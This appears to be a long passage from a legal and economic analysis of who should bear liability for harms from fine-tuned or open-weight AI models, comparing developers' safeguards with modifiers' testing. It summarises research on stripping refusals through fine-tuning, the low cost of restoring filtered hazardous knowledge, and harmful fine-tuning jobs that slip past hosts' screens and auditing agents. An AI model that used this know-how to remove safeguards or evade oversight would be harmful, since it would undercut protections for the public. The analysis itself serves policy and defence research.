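After the attacks, the TAR models scored close to chance in two of the fields and not far above it in biosecurity. None of the older methods in the comparison kept the biosecurity score below 61 percent. But the TAR models lost an average of 10.6 percentage points on other subjects, and that loss counts towards the cost of the safeguard under Calabresi's test.

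TAR did much less for refusals. After tampering, the TAR model still answered 63.9 percent of harmful requests on average, against 72.5 percent for a model with ordinary refusal training. The TAR model's conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. The developer would lose more than a fifth of the conversation score to prevent about one in eight of the harmful answers, which looks like a poor trade-off.

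Tamirisa and colleagues suggested that a developer might fall short of reasonable care if anyone can easily adapt its model to cause critical harm. But a court applying the Hand formula would have to weigh a large loss of general performance against safeguards that offer uncertain protection.

### What outside testers find

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested defences of this kind much harder in *TamperBench*. They used 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had hardened, one of them with TAR. They tampered with each model in nine ways, from harmless fine-tuning to deliberate attacks, and tried each way 40 times with different settings. An automated grader scored the replies to harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was.

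For each model and kind of tampering, the researchers kept the most harmful result among those where the model lost no more than 10 percent of its score on a general knowledge test. They set this limit because a badly damaged model may comply with every request and still be no help to a criminal. Every model's highest harmfulness score was above 0.74, including those of all five hardened models.

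The 40 trials probably explain much of the difference from earlier results. A defence that holds against one set of training settings can fail against another, and a patient attacker can keep trying different settings, just as the testers did. These results are worst cases, though, and a hardened model may still force an attacker to search longer for settings that work, which gives a little protection against hobbyists.

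Hossain and colleagues say the field has a crisis of realistic evaluation, and take their main example from Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Papers that propose a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but when others attack the same kinds of defence, the best last several hundred steps. The few techniques that last longer tend to make the model noticeably less knowledgeable or fluent.

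This should make a court cautious about a developer's own figures, because a developer could honestly report that its refusals survived every attack it tried, and a stranger could still remove them the following week. It also helps the developer, because a claimant who argues that the developer should have used a tamper-resistant method will have trouble naming one that works.

### What deliberate removal costs

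Removing refusals is cheap. Casper and colleagues estimate that even an attack lasting thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Refusals rarely withstand that many steps, so removing them from a small model should usually cost less.

An attacker who removes a model's safeguards also loses little of its general ability. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI removed the refusals from a copy of its open-weight model, gpt-oss, before releasing the original. The altered copy refused almost no harmful requests, and its general abilities stayed about the same.

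Very large models raise the bill. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that fine-tuning the largest open-weight models, or even running them, takes substantial computing and expertise, so that the risk at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced people. (The framework is a joint work of Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, which develops the open-weight GLM models and so has a commercial interest in the subject.)

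But once someone with the skill and equipment has stripped the safeguards and published the result, people with neither can download it. Casper and colleagues note that people have already published thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. In the second of the three cases, the stranger who broke into a company's network spent nothing on removing the safeguards.

Suppose a better defence raised the cost of removing a model's safeguards from $30 to $300 (both figures are invented). If 10,000 people download the altered copy, the cost per user rises from 0.3 cents to 3 cents, so the tenfold increase would change very little. To make a real difference, the defence would have to make removal too expensive or too difficult for nearly everyone who might want to publish an altered copy.

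### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

Refusal training leaves most of a model's knowledge in place, which is one reason fine-tuning can so easily make it accessible again. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent models from acquiring hazardous knowledge at all. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text, and for some of the models they removed material related to biological threats from the training data.

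The filter first flags documents that contain two or more terms from a list of suspicious words, such as "pathogen". This flags about 8 percent of the pre-training documents, and a small AI classifier then selects which of these to drop. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the classifier used 0.83 percent as much computation as training the model.

The share may have been larger in money. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, which is 2,880 chip-hours, or about $11,500 at $4 an hour. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, so training the model would have taken around 19,000 chip-hours if the chips ran at a typical third of their top speed. On that rough estimate, filtering took about 15 percent as much chip time as training. The share should shrink for bigger models, however, because checking a document takes the same amount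 of computing regardless of the size of the model trained on it.

A model can often answer multiple-choice questions without knowing the subject. On the standard test of biological threat knowledge, always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. They also ran a version that never showed the model the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Filtering did not reduce the models' knowledge of other subjects.

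O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the missing material, using up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this as models given the best available safeguards after training. The researchers left TAR out of the comparison because it was expensive and delicate, and because outside testers had found that it held up poorly against fine-tuning and made models less fluent.

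Another of their results may matter more for a modifier with harmless purposes. Fine-tuning the filtered models on ordinary encyclopedia articles restored none of the missing knowledge, but fine-tuning on the same articles quickly undid one of the leading safeguards that developers add after training. A firm that fine-tunes a filtered model on unrelated data therefore keeps this protection without having to maintain it or even know about it.

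The biology company in the third case is in a very different position because training on its virology data is more or less what O'Brien and colleagues did when they attacked their models. A filter has the same effect on a research company as on an attacker.

### Finer filters

Casper worked on *Deep Ignorance*, *TamperBench* and the review of open problems, so results from other groups are useful. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents. A harmless article may contain two dangerous sentences, and a document filter must either keep those sentences or remove the entire article. Their filter hides only the relevant words during training.

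Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, too small to provide much evidence about real weapons knowledge, so they removed medicine instead and tried to preserve the neighbouring subject of biology. An unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as their largest filtered model with about one 7,000th of the computation. Filtering whole documents was less effective, because an unfiltered model then needed about one 30th of the computation.

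The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It did slightly worse in biology and showed no measurable loss in other subjects. The classifier that chose the tokens was small and cost little to run compared with training the model. But it made mistakes, and even a slightly higher error rate made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by filtering more aggressively, but this makes the model worse at everything.

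Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned the filtered models on medical papers until they performed as well as the unfiltered one. For the largest model, this took 13 times as many tokens with token filtering as with "unlearning", a method meant to erase knowledge after training. With whole-document filtering, it took only 1.5 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues reported a much larger advantage for a document filter, though they used larger models, a different subject and a different measure of success.

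### What it costs to put the knowledge back

Filtering is less secure than these comparisons with other methods can make it sound. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculated in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that, for somebody who already had suitable data, one run of the attack in *Deep Ignorance* would take about 10 hours on a modern chip, or $50.

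Their own experiments used protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of sentences. Biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein, but someone could misuse them to help design a dangerous virus. Developers usually publish the weights, and some already leave viral data out of training as a safeguard.

Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes with and without viral proteins. Removing the viral proteins and their close relatives, about 5 percent of the data, made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but had almost no effect on their predictions of other proteins. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on viral sequences until they predicted viral proteins as well as the unfiltered models did. The table shows how much the chip time for this fine-tuning cost. The dollar figure for the largest model is published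 in the paper, and the others are calculated from the paper's computing figures at the same rate of $4 an hour.

| Parameters | Cost of restoring the lost ability |
|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Less than 15 cents |
| 150 million | About $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | About $13 to $15 |
| 3 billion | $47 to $79 |

Restoring the ability to predict the effects of mutations cost even less, roughly $16 to $23 for the largest model. These figures exclude the cost of finding the data, which is low for proteins because most protein data is public. Other kinds of dangerous knowledge may be harder to collect. For instance, the documents that O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack come from a set that its makers share only with people who register. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether data is a real obstacle for attackers.

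The protein study also comes closest to directly testing the biology company's case. A company that fine-tunes on viral data for good reasons would restore the ability at the same price, as a by-product of its work. It would also be more able than the developer to know this had happened, since it chose the data.

### Actively suppressing a subject during training

Filtering removes examples of a subject but does not train the model to be bad at it. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) adds training that does. After every 50 steps of ordinary training on filtered text, it takes one step in the opposite direction, which makes the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. Because this continues throughout pre-training, the model never builds up much medical knowledge that a later attack could recover.

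The models had between 113 million and 1.03 billion parameters. At the largest size, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to make the model match an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million with filtering alone. This twentyfold increase required about one extra training step in 50. Compared with filtering alone, performance was somewhat worse on biology and slightly worse on general knowledge.

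The barrier is tiny in absolute terms. The 2.09 million tokens are 0.010 percent of what the model was pre-trained on, and processing them would cost about four cents at the chip prices that Maiwald and colleagues assumed. These figures may exaggerate how completely the attack succeeds. Learning to predict the text of medical papers is easier than learning medicine, and the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the filtered one when the attack ended.

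One side experiment shows how misleading a model's behaviour before tampering can be. In a variant of the method, ordinary training and suppression shared some of the records that guide each weight update. By the end of pre-training, the model looked far worse at medicine than under the original method. Nearly all of that extra suppression vanished within the first few steps of an attack, so a developer who tested only the finished model would have chosen the wrong variant.

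### Whether bigger models are harder to restore

The models that cause most concern are many times larger than any of these, so the effect of size on recovery matters. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover, relative to the amount of pre-training. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite for protein models. Filtering left larger models further behind, and this outweighed their faster learning.

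Glarou and Jaggi's results fall between the two. As the models grew, the number of tokens needed for recovery fell slightly with filtering alone, from 130,000 to 100,000, but rose more than fivefold with suppression added.

If the cost kept rising in proportion to size, as it roughly did between the two largest protein models, restoring a model with 300 billion parameters would cost about $5,000 to $8,000, though nobody has tested this. That would deter many hobbyists but hardly any companies, and once someone published a restored copy, everyone else could use it. Rathi and Radford themselves worry that greater size could also weaken filtering, because a large enough model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that slip past the filter.

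### What filtering cannot cover

Filtering works best on knowledge that few people need. Rathi and Radford tested it on medicine, a convenient subject, and their results show what happens when the filtered knowledge is useful. One of their filtered models described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. A hospital software firm could not build on that model, and would have to restore the medical knowledge or choose another developer.

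Computer security is a harder case, because people who defend a network need to know much of what attackers know. Casper and colleagues list it among the open questions for filtering. A developer that keeps its weights private could offer a filtered model to the public and an unfiltered one to trusted customers, as Rathi and Radford suggest. A developer that publishes its weights can't separate the two groups, so it must choose one level of knowledge for everybody. Filtering therefore offers little help against the network intruder in the second case, unless the developer gives up much of the model's usefulness for legitimate security work.

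Casper and colleagues find that filtering training data can make a model durably ignorant of a whole science, but that it doesn't durably prevent toxic language or make refusals last. In the first case, the answer that harmed the patient might have been an ordinary fact about a medicine, which a clinical model has to know. The safeguard there is the model's tendency to respond well, which the developer cannot create by deleting documents.

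Some researchers feared that filtering would make refusal harder to teach, since a model might fail to recognise a subject it knew nothing about. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and did not start refusing ordinary requests. The model trained with whole medical documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. So filtering and refusal training can support each other, depending on the filter.

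A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered well when each question came with the relevant scientific abstract. Adding another safeguard after training helped with this, but no combination they tried withstood every attack. It is unclear how much this matters in practice, because a person who can find the right paper can usually read it too, though an expert model might be better at finding and understanding it.

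Filtering did little for gpt-oss, the one large commercial model in this literature. OpenAI screened its training data for hazardous material and cut several collections of biology text by about half. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from gpt-oss and from o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. The two then did about equally well on biology. This is not very surprising, since a model can still learn a subject from half the usual text. It suggests that a court can learn very little from a developer's statement that it filtered its data, unless the developer also tested the effect and discloses how much it removed. Casper and colleagues complain that the documents developers publish with their models often leave this information out.

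Finally, filters remove a lot of harmless text. The stronger filter in *Deep Ignorance* skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the word list had flagged, which was 8.42 percent of the pre-training documents. Glarou and Jaggi removed a fifth of all their training tokens. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately chose to remove too much rather than too little and saw no damage to unrelated abilities, but their models were not competitive products. Losing harmless text may do more harm to a commercial developer that is short of good scientific text. The developer also takes a large risk, because it may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long and expensive training run, and would then have to start again.

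Only the developer can take this precaution, however, because a modifier receives the weights after pre-training and cannot remove a subject from the data that produced them. By November 2026, Tse and colleagues regarded data filtering as one of the most durable defences available, and recommended combining it with others. They judged that trained refusals and attempts to erase knowledge after pre-training often fail within a few steps of fine-tuning.

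### Testing a worsened version before release

A developer that cannot stop people from removing its safeguards can still test what the model could do without them. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI removed the refusals from versions of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and trained them to be as capable as possible in biology and computer hacking. It did not publish the weights of these versions.

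Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills and a computing budget of over a million dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch. Testing a model against this attacker is far more demanding than checking whether the released version refuses harmful requests. The released version scored zero on one test of biological threat questions because it would not answer them, while the version modified to be more harmful scored above human experts.

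OpenAI's threshold for serious concern is "High" capability, which in biology means giving beginners meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The worsened gpt-oss generally scored below o3, a private OpenAI model that the company had already rated below that threshold, though it beat o3 by one point on one biology test. It remained well short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a non-profit, helped run separate tests and found the worsened model about equal to o3.

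According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group reviewed these results and concluded that the worsened model did not reach High capability in biology, chemistry or hacking. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models and found that, on most biology tests, at least one already did about as well. Both findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

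The test gives the developer a better estimate of the harm that would follow if the safeguards disappeared, though it does not make any safeguard last longer. A court would need an estimate of that harm to apply Hand's formula, so it is hard to excuse a developer who releases a powerful model without running the test. The developer is also much better equipped to run it than a small modifier. OpenAI, for example, used its own best training methods and some data that outsiders did not have.

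OpenAI's use of the results has some weaknesses. The company compared its worsened model with other open-weight models that it had not worsened, so it probably underestimated what those models could do. That error makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. More seriously, the comparison gets easier to pass with every release. If each new model is allowed to be slightly more dangerous than the last, a series of acceptable steps can add up to a large increase in risk. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers review the total increase from time to time.

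A test in 2025 also cannot cover training methods developed later, while the published weights remain available for as long as anyone keeps a copy. The test covered only extreme harms. A modified model that can't help a beginner make a biological weapon could still do a lot of damage in a fraud or give a vulnerable patient terrible advice.

In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported this kind of test before release. Tse and colleagues now call it a necessary step, and want developers to try a wide range of modifications in case one brings out an ability that the others don't. They also describe a way for developers to keep some control during testing. Z.AI, for example, first gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, then opened it to customers through its own servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety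 evaluations.

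## What can a developer prevent when fine-tuning runs on its own servers?

In hosted fine-tuning, the developer can check who the customer is, screen the customer's examples, add safety examples, test the finished model, filter its answers, keep records of its use, and switch it off. A developer that has published its weights can do none of this when someone modifies the model on their own computers, because it doesn't know who the modifier is, never receives the training data or the finished model, doesn't see the questions people ask, and has no control over the modifier's copy.

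### Who offers hosted fine-tuning, and at what price

In January 2024, Stanford HAI, an AI institute, listed six large companies that let customers fine-tune their models or planned to: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon. OpenAI stopped taking new fine-tuning customers in May 2026, and existing customers won't be able to start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027.

Microsoft, by contrast, has extended fine-tuning support for two OpenAI models that it runs on its own cloud. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on the company's blog, said that current customers could keep training both models and that hundreds of customers had used fine-tuned versions. Google still offers fine-tuning of its Gemini models (Google Cloud, *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*). According to Tessl, a software company,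 businesses can also still fine-tune Anthropic's Claude through Amazon.

The company that runs the fine-tuning (the host) is not always the model's developer. Google, for example, fine-tunes open-weight models from other companies, including Meta's Llama and Z.AI's GLM (Google Cloud, *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*). A customer who dislikes the host's checks on one of these models can download the weights and train the model elsewhere.

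The service is cheap. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists a price of $25 per million training tokens for GPT-4.1 and $5 for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. If the hospital software firm in the first case were an existing customer and its 10,000 clinical examples averaged 500 tokens each, one pass through them would cost $125 on GPT-4.1 or $25 on the mini version.

### Checking the customer and the data

A host can start by verifying its customers' identities. In 2025, for example, OpenAI required this of its lower-volume business customers before they could use its o3 model. An identity check reveals little about what a customer plans to do, but it gives an injured person someone to sue, unlike in the second case, where the uploader is anonymous.

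A developer that keeps its weights private can also restrict dangerous abilities to selected customers. OpenAI sells a computer security model and a life sciences model under programmes called "Trusted Access". The security model costs twice as much as its general GPT-6 Astra model, and the life sciences model costs one and a half times as much. The biology company in the third case might use a model like this instead of training its own on virology data. OpenAI would then know who had the ability and could take it away.

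The developer can then screen the training data. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes an automatic screen for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If the screen finds content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer pays nothing. Customers can't change the thresholds. OpenAI also rejects files that contain too many examples that break its usage policies, or that are designed to teach a model to break them.

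These screens sometimes reject data that customers need. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, reported that Microsoft's screen had blocked an organisation's fine-tuning job because the data contained violent examples. The organisation said it needed those examples to build a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. Microsoft had already let it change the filters on its deployed models, but that permission didn't cover training data. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's forum, another customer complained that OpenAI had rejected a clean data set, although the same data had worked with GPT-3.5. Neither complaint shows how often this happens.

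Screens also miss harmful data. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) assembled eight harmful fine-tuning jobs from earlier research, deliberately choosing difficult ones. Basic content moderation of the training data caught none of them. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) also showed that data can pass safety screening and still make a model misbehave. The hospital firm's clinical notes would probably pass too.

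### Adding safety examples

The host is in a better position than its customers to preserve the model's refusals during training. If it developed the model, it has the original safety data, and it could build a method such as Dark Experience Replay into its service once and use it for every customer.

OpenAI, Microsoft and Google don't mention doing this in their fine-tuning guides. OpenAI tells customers which safety tests their model failed but leaves the repair to them. They can consult OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour for ideas about what data to add. Caution may be justified because safety training can also make a model refuse requests it should answer, and a hospital and a children's homework service would want different settings. But the host could offer a safe default and let customers adjust it within limits.

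Repairing a model after bad training is less dependable. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The model gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test, but still misbehaved in some contexts that resembled the original bad data. A host that finds a serious problem in the data should probably have the customer fix the data and retrain from the original model.

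### Testing the finished model

Testing the finished model can reveal damage that a data screen misses because it isn't visible in the training examples. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories in which the company tests each model, including violence, illegal acts and instructions for self-harm. If too many answers fail in any category, OpenAI blocks the model from use. Microsoft holds a simulated conversation with the model and blocks it if too many answers are harmful.

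Google's published approach is looser. Google Cloud offers an optional evaluation after training, but its guide includes no safety test that a model must pass. The tuning controls listed in Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* documentation cover things like where the data stays and who controls the encryption keys. These protect the customer's data but don't show whether the model still refuses dangerous requests.

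Tests like these can be unstable. In another forum post, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a data set that had once produced a passing model now produced a failing one with the same settings. The customer was told that OpenAI had released an update to stop this from happening again.

OpenAI and Microsoft give no error rates for their tests in these guides, so the experiments by Egler and colleagues are the best available evidence on how well a host could detect harmful fine-tuning. The researchers used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, as an auditor. It could read the training data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, and run safety tests adapted to what it found. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers audited the eight harmful jobs and five harmless ones 20 times each. The table shows how many audits of harmful jobs raised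 an alarm when the score threshold allowed false alarms in 1 percent of the audits of harmless jobs.

| What the auditor could do | Harmful jobs caught (percent) |
|---|---|
| Run a standard safety test only | 19.4 |
| Read the training data only | 23.1 |
| Read the data and question both models | 20.3 |
| The same, with ten audits and a final reviewer | 50.7 |
| Use every tool, in a single audit | 56.2 |

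One audit with data and questions cost about $1, while the fine-tuning cost $120 on average. Ten such audits and a reviewer would cost somewhat over $10, less than a tenth of the cost of the fine-tuning.

I would not put much weight on the exact figures.

The five harmless jobs produced only 100 audits, so a 1 percent false alarm rate means one false alarm. At that rate, the share of harmful jobs caught fell from 56.2 to 4.2 percent when Egler and colleagues removed one tool, the ability to write and run code. At a 5 percent false alarm rate, the two versions caught almost the same share, 60.1 and 59.5 percent. These results suggest that a good audit in 2025 caught about half of the harmful jobs designed to escape notice. A newer model might well do better, but attackers can adapt too.

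Even a low rate of false alarms can create a lot of work, because most customers are honest. Suppose a host receives 10,000 jobs and ten of them are malicious (an invented figure). The fullest audit would catch five or six and raise about 100 false alarms. Somebody would have to review the flagged jobs, or the host would turn away about 100 legitimate customers.

Some of these alarms would still be useful. Egler and colleagues counted an alarm as false whenever the customer's purpose was harmless, but their auditor sometimes gave harmless jobs high scores because the training really had weakened the model's safeguards. A dangerous answer can hurt a patient even if the customer meant well, so when safeguards may have been weakened by accident, the host should check whether the finished model is safe. The customer's intentions matter much less. Egler and colleagues found that subtle damage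 of this kind remained hard to judge.

### After the model goes into use

The host can keep checking after the public starts using the model. OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that OpenAI can hold back an answer while it runs further checks, and cancel the answer if it doesn't pass. OpenAI can also block a person from its models when it is confident that they have broken its rules, so the hospital firm's other patients could keep using the assistant.

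Customers' wish for privacy complicates record-keeping. When Microsoft tests a fine-tuned model, it keeps only the verdict on whether the customer may deploy it. For one of its hosting arrangements, Microsoft says that the models don't store prompts or answers, and that it doesn't share them with the company that supplied the model. A developer whose model Microsoft hosts this way could know little more about its use than if it had published the weights. The hospital firm would be wise to keep its own records of conversations and test results, with suitable protection for patients.

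The host's strongest power is to withdraw a model. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will stop working on OpenAI's service on 14 January 2027, when the company retires the original models. This retirement is routine, but OpenAI could withdraw a dangerous model the same way, and its policy allows shorter notice when safety requires it. Withdrawal cuts off every user at once, which no developer can do with published weights. But it only helps after somebody has noticed the problem, and it also takes the model away from people who were using it safely.

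### What the customer still knows better

A host sees the customer's data but may not know what it is for. A customer could use violent text to train a model to write threats or to detect them, and Ayala's organisation knew which it was doing. Specialist data is even harder to judge. The auditor built by Egler and colleagues gave high risk scores to a harmless data set about proteins and disease because it misclassified the contents as false medical information. A host might make the same mistake with the biology company's virology data, or approve data that a virologist would have rejected.

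The customer also knows who will use the model. The hospital firm can expect questions from patients in crisis, and its clinicians can recognise an outdated dose in the training data. None of OpenAI's 13 categories is specific to medicine, and Chhabra and colleagues found that a medical model can pass a general safety test and still fail a medical one. OpenAI tells customers to run their own evaluations for their intended use, and Microsoft applies the same considerations to fine-tuned models as to its other language models.

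When a developer hosts fine-tuning, it can take general precautions at lower cost than its customers, because it can build a data screen or a refusal test once and use it on thousands of jobs. Tests that depend on a customer's field and users still cost less for the customer to run. Neither can do the other's part well, so both should take care.

### Should the host answer for its checks?

By a rough calculation, the host should at least pay for a basic audit. Suppose one job in 1,000 is harmful, and each false alarm costs $200 in staff time and delay. The $1 audit then costs $3 per job, including false alarms, and catches about a fifth of the harmful jobs. It passes Hand's formula if the expected damage from a harmful job is more than about $15,000. Using ten audits and a reviewer costs about $10 more per job, which is worthwhile if the expected damage is above roughly $33,000. A harmful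 job with a 1 percent chance of causing a $5 million injury has an expected damage of $50,000, so it would justify both.

This assumes that catching a job prevents the harm. An attacker whom OpenAI turns away can fine-tune an open-weight model instead, and GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so newer open models are probably at least as capable. The host's checks prevent more harm when its model is much more capable than any model people can download. The checks may also be more useful for helping honest customers than for stopping attackers, because a hospital firm that learns its assistant has stopped refusing dangerous requests will normally want to fix it.

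Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability because developers receive only part of the benefit from their models. That objection is also weaker here, because a host charges for the training and again each time someone uses the model, so it can include the cost of checking in its prices. If liability went much further than that, hosts might close their services and send customers to open weights, where only the customer checks anything.

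A negligence rule seems to fit best. A host should pay when it skips a cheap general test, ignores a bad result, or leaves a model running after learning of the danger. It shouldn't pay merely because its audit missed a well-hidden attack, or because a medical firm never tested its model on medical questions.

An injured patient could have difficulty proving carelessness, because they can't see the host's tests and the host may have kept only the overall result. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts let a claim reach the jury without further proof of carelessness when a model clearly falls short of the safety people may legitimately expect. Ramakrishnan also warns that liability can discourage developers from investigating risks, because their findings may become evidence against them. Courts could reduce that problem by treating a host that never tested the model at least as severely as one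 that tested it and missed something.

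## Which party is cheaper once the costs are set side by side?

A developer pays for a safeguard once per model, while each modifier pays for its own precautions. With enough modifiers, the developer is the cheaper party, provided its safeguard still works after they change the model. Safeguards often stop working after such changes, so the cheaper party differs between the hospital software firm, the anonymous uploader and the biology company.

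### One payment or a thousand

Suppose a developer spends $10 million training a model and could filter dangerous material out of the data for 1 percent of that, or $100,000. Suppose 1,000 modifiers could each prevent the same harm by spending $2,000 on testing and repair. Together the modifiers would spend $2 million, twenty times as much as the developer. If there were only ten modifiers, they would spend $20,000, less than the developer. The dollar figures in this section are assumptions unless a source is named.

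Let F be the developer's cost, c the cost to each modifier and N the number of modifiers. If both precautions work equally well, the developer is cheaper when

N > F / c,

which here means more than 50 modifiers.

The break-even number of modifiers depends heavily on the assumptions. One percent is close to the share of computing that O'Brien and colleagues estimated for their classifier, but judging by the chip time for their small model, the share was nearer 15 percent. At 15 percent, the filter costs $1.5 million and the developer is cheaper only if there are more than 750 modifiers. For the modifier, $2,000 buys a fairly modest check. The medical firm's full programme of training runs and tests cost about $20,000, and at that price a $100,000 filter is cheaper with as few as six modifiers.

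The two precautions will rarely prevent the same share of the harm. If the developer's precaution stops a share e₁ and the modifiers' precautions stop a share e₂, the developer prevents harm at a lower cost per dollar when

N > (F / c) × (e₂ / e₁).

If testing stops 80 percent of the harm and the filter stops 10 percent, the break-even point rises from 50 modifiers to 400.

Comparing harm prevented per dollar can mislead, however. Suppose there are 1,000 modifiers, and each one's model would cause $10,000 of expected harm if nobody took care. A developer's filter that stops 10 percent of the harm prevents $1 million of it for $100,000, or $10 of harm for each dollar spent. Testing by the modifiers prevents $8 million for $2 million, or $4 for each dollar. The developer is cheaper by this measure, but $9 million of harm would remain if only the developer acted.

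The combined cost of harm and precautions matters more for Calabresi's test. The table shows the lowest total in each situation, in millions of dollars, and who has to act to reach it. Testing prevents 80 percent of the harm that remains after filtering.

| Number of modifiers | Filter stops 10% of harm | Filter stops 50% | Filter stops 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Modifiers only (0.08) | Modifiers only (0.08) | Modifiers only (0.08) |
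| 200 | Modifiers only (0.8) | Both (0.7) | Developer only (0.5) |
| 1,000 | Both (3.9) | Both (3.1) | Developer only (2.1) |

With 20 modifiers, the filter is never worth its price. With 1,000 modifiers, a filter that stops 80 percent of the harm makes further testing wasteful, because each modifier would spend $2,000 to prevent another $1,600 of harm. A weaker filter leaves enough harm that testing is worthwhile too.

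These totals leave out the cost to people who needed the filtered material. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 modifiers each have to spend $20,000 restoring it or switching to another model. That adds $1 million to the cost of filtering. If the filter stops half the harm, the total with both parties acting rises from $3.1 million to $4.1 million, slightly more than the $4 million total for relying on the modifiers alone.

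A developer might reduce this loss by keeping a fuller version for trusted users. Rathi and Radford think a developer could train filtered material back into a model fairly efficiently. Maiwald and colleagues describe another technique that confines dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model during training, so that the developer can remove that part before release.

### How many modifiers there are, and how much harm they cause

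*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. It traced which models people had fine-tuned from which others and found that these family trees varied widely in size. The developer of a popular model can therefore expect far more than 50 modifiers, while the developer of an obscure one may have hardly any. Many uploaded models probably have few users, so counting models exaggerates how many need careful testing.

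*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that 7 percent of downloads are of models that people have modified at least twice. If the hospital firm builds on a medical model that someone else has already fine-tuned, two modifiers could have prevented the harm, and the firm may know very little about what the other did.

The amount of harm is much less certain than the number of modifiers. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) is the fullest study of how to regulate modifiers. It found surprisingly few verifiable cases of modifiers causing concrete harm, possibly because it is hard to prove that a modification was the cause.

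If the expected harm per model were $1,000 instead of $10,000, each modifier would spend $2,000 on testing to prevent $800 of harm, and a court applying Hand's formula shouldn't require it. A filter that stopped 80 percent of the harm would cost $100,000 and still prevent $800,000 of harm across 1,000 models. So when the harm is small and spread over many models, only a shared safeguard may be worth buying. Expected harm also varies widely around the average, so a medical assistant needs testing much more than a model that writes product descriptions in a house style.

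### What each party can know

Williams and colleagues doubt that either party knows enough to control the risk alone. A modifier may know only partly how the developer built the model. It may also have limited access to the model, especially through a programming interface, and could weaken the safeguards without realising. A developer is unlikely to predict or prevent every risk that other people's changes could create.

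Both points are right, but I think the developer's problem is harder to solve. The hospital firm can get much of the information it lacks by testing the model before and after fine-tuning. A developer would have to anticipate many different data sets and uses, most of which don't exist when it releases the model. Williams and colleagues partly accept this. They note that a modifier may foresee risks more easily when it works in a particular field, and that a modifier that holds the weights may be better able to find and fix problems than one that uses an interface.

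Their recommendations nevertheless start with the developer. They want governments to issue voluntary guidance for both parties, require developers to consider likely modifications in their risk assessments, and later impose duties on modifiers if enough harm still occurs. Those duties would apply only to people who modify a regulated model, and only if they knowingly make a significant change to its safeguards or have some other reason to think they have created an unacceptable risk. These modifiers would have to register and show that the risk is acceptable or that they have dealt with it.

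A modifier might show this by proving that its changes stay within limits the developer has already tested. That would divide the work sensibly, because the developer would pay for the expensive tests once and each modifier would pay only for a comparison.

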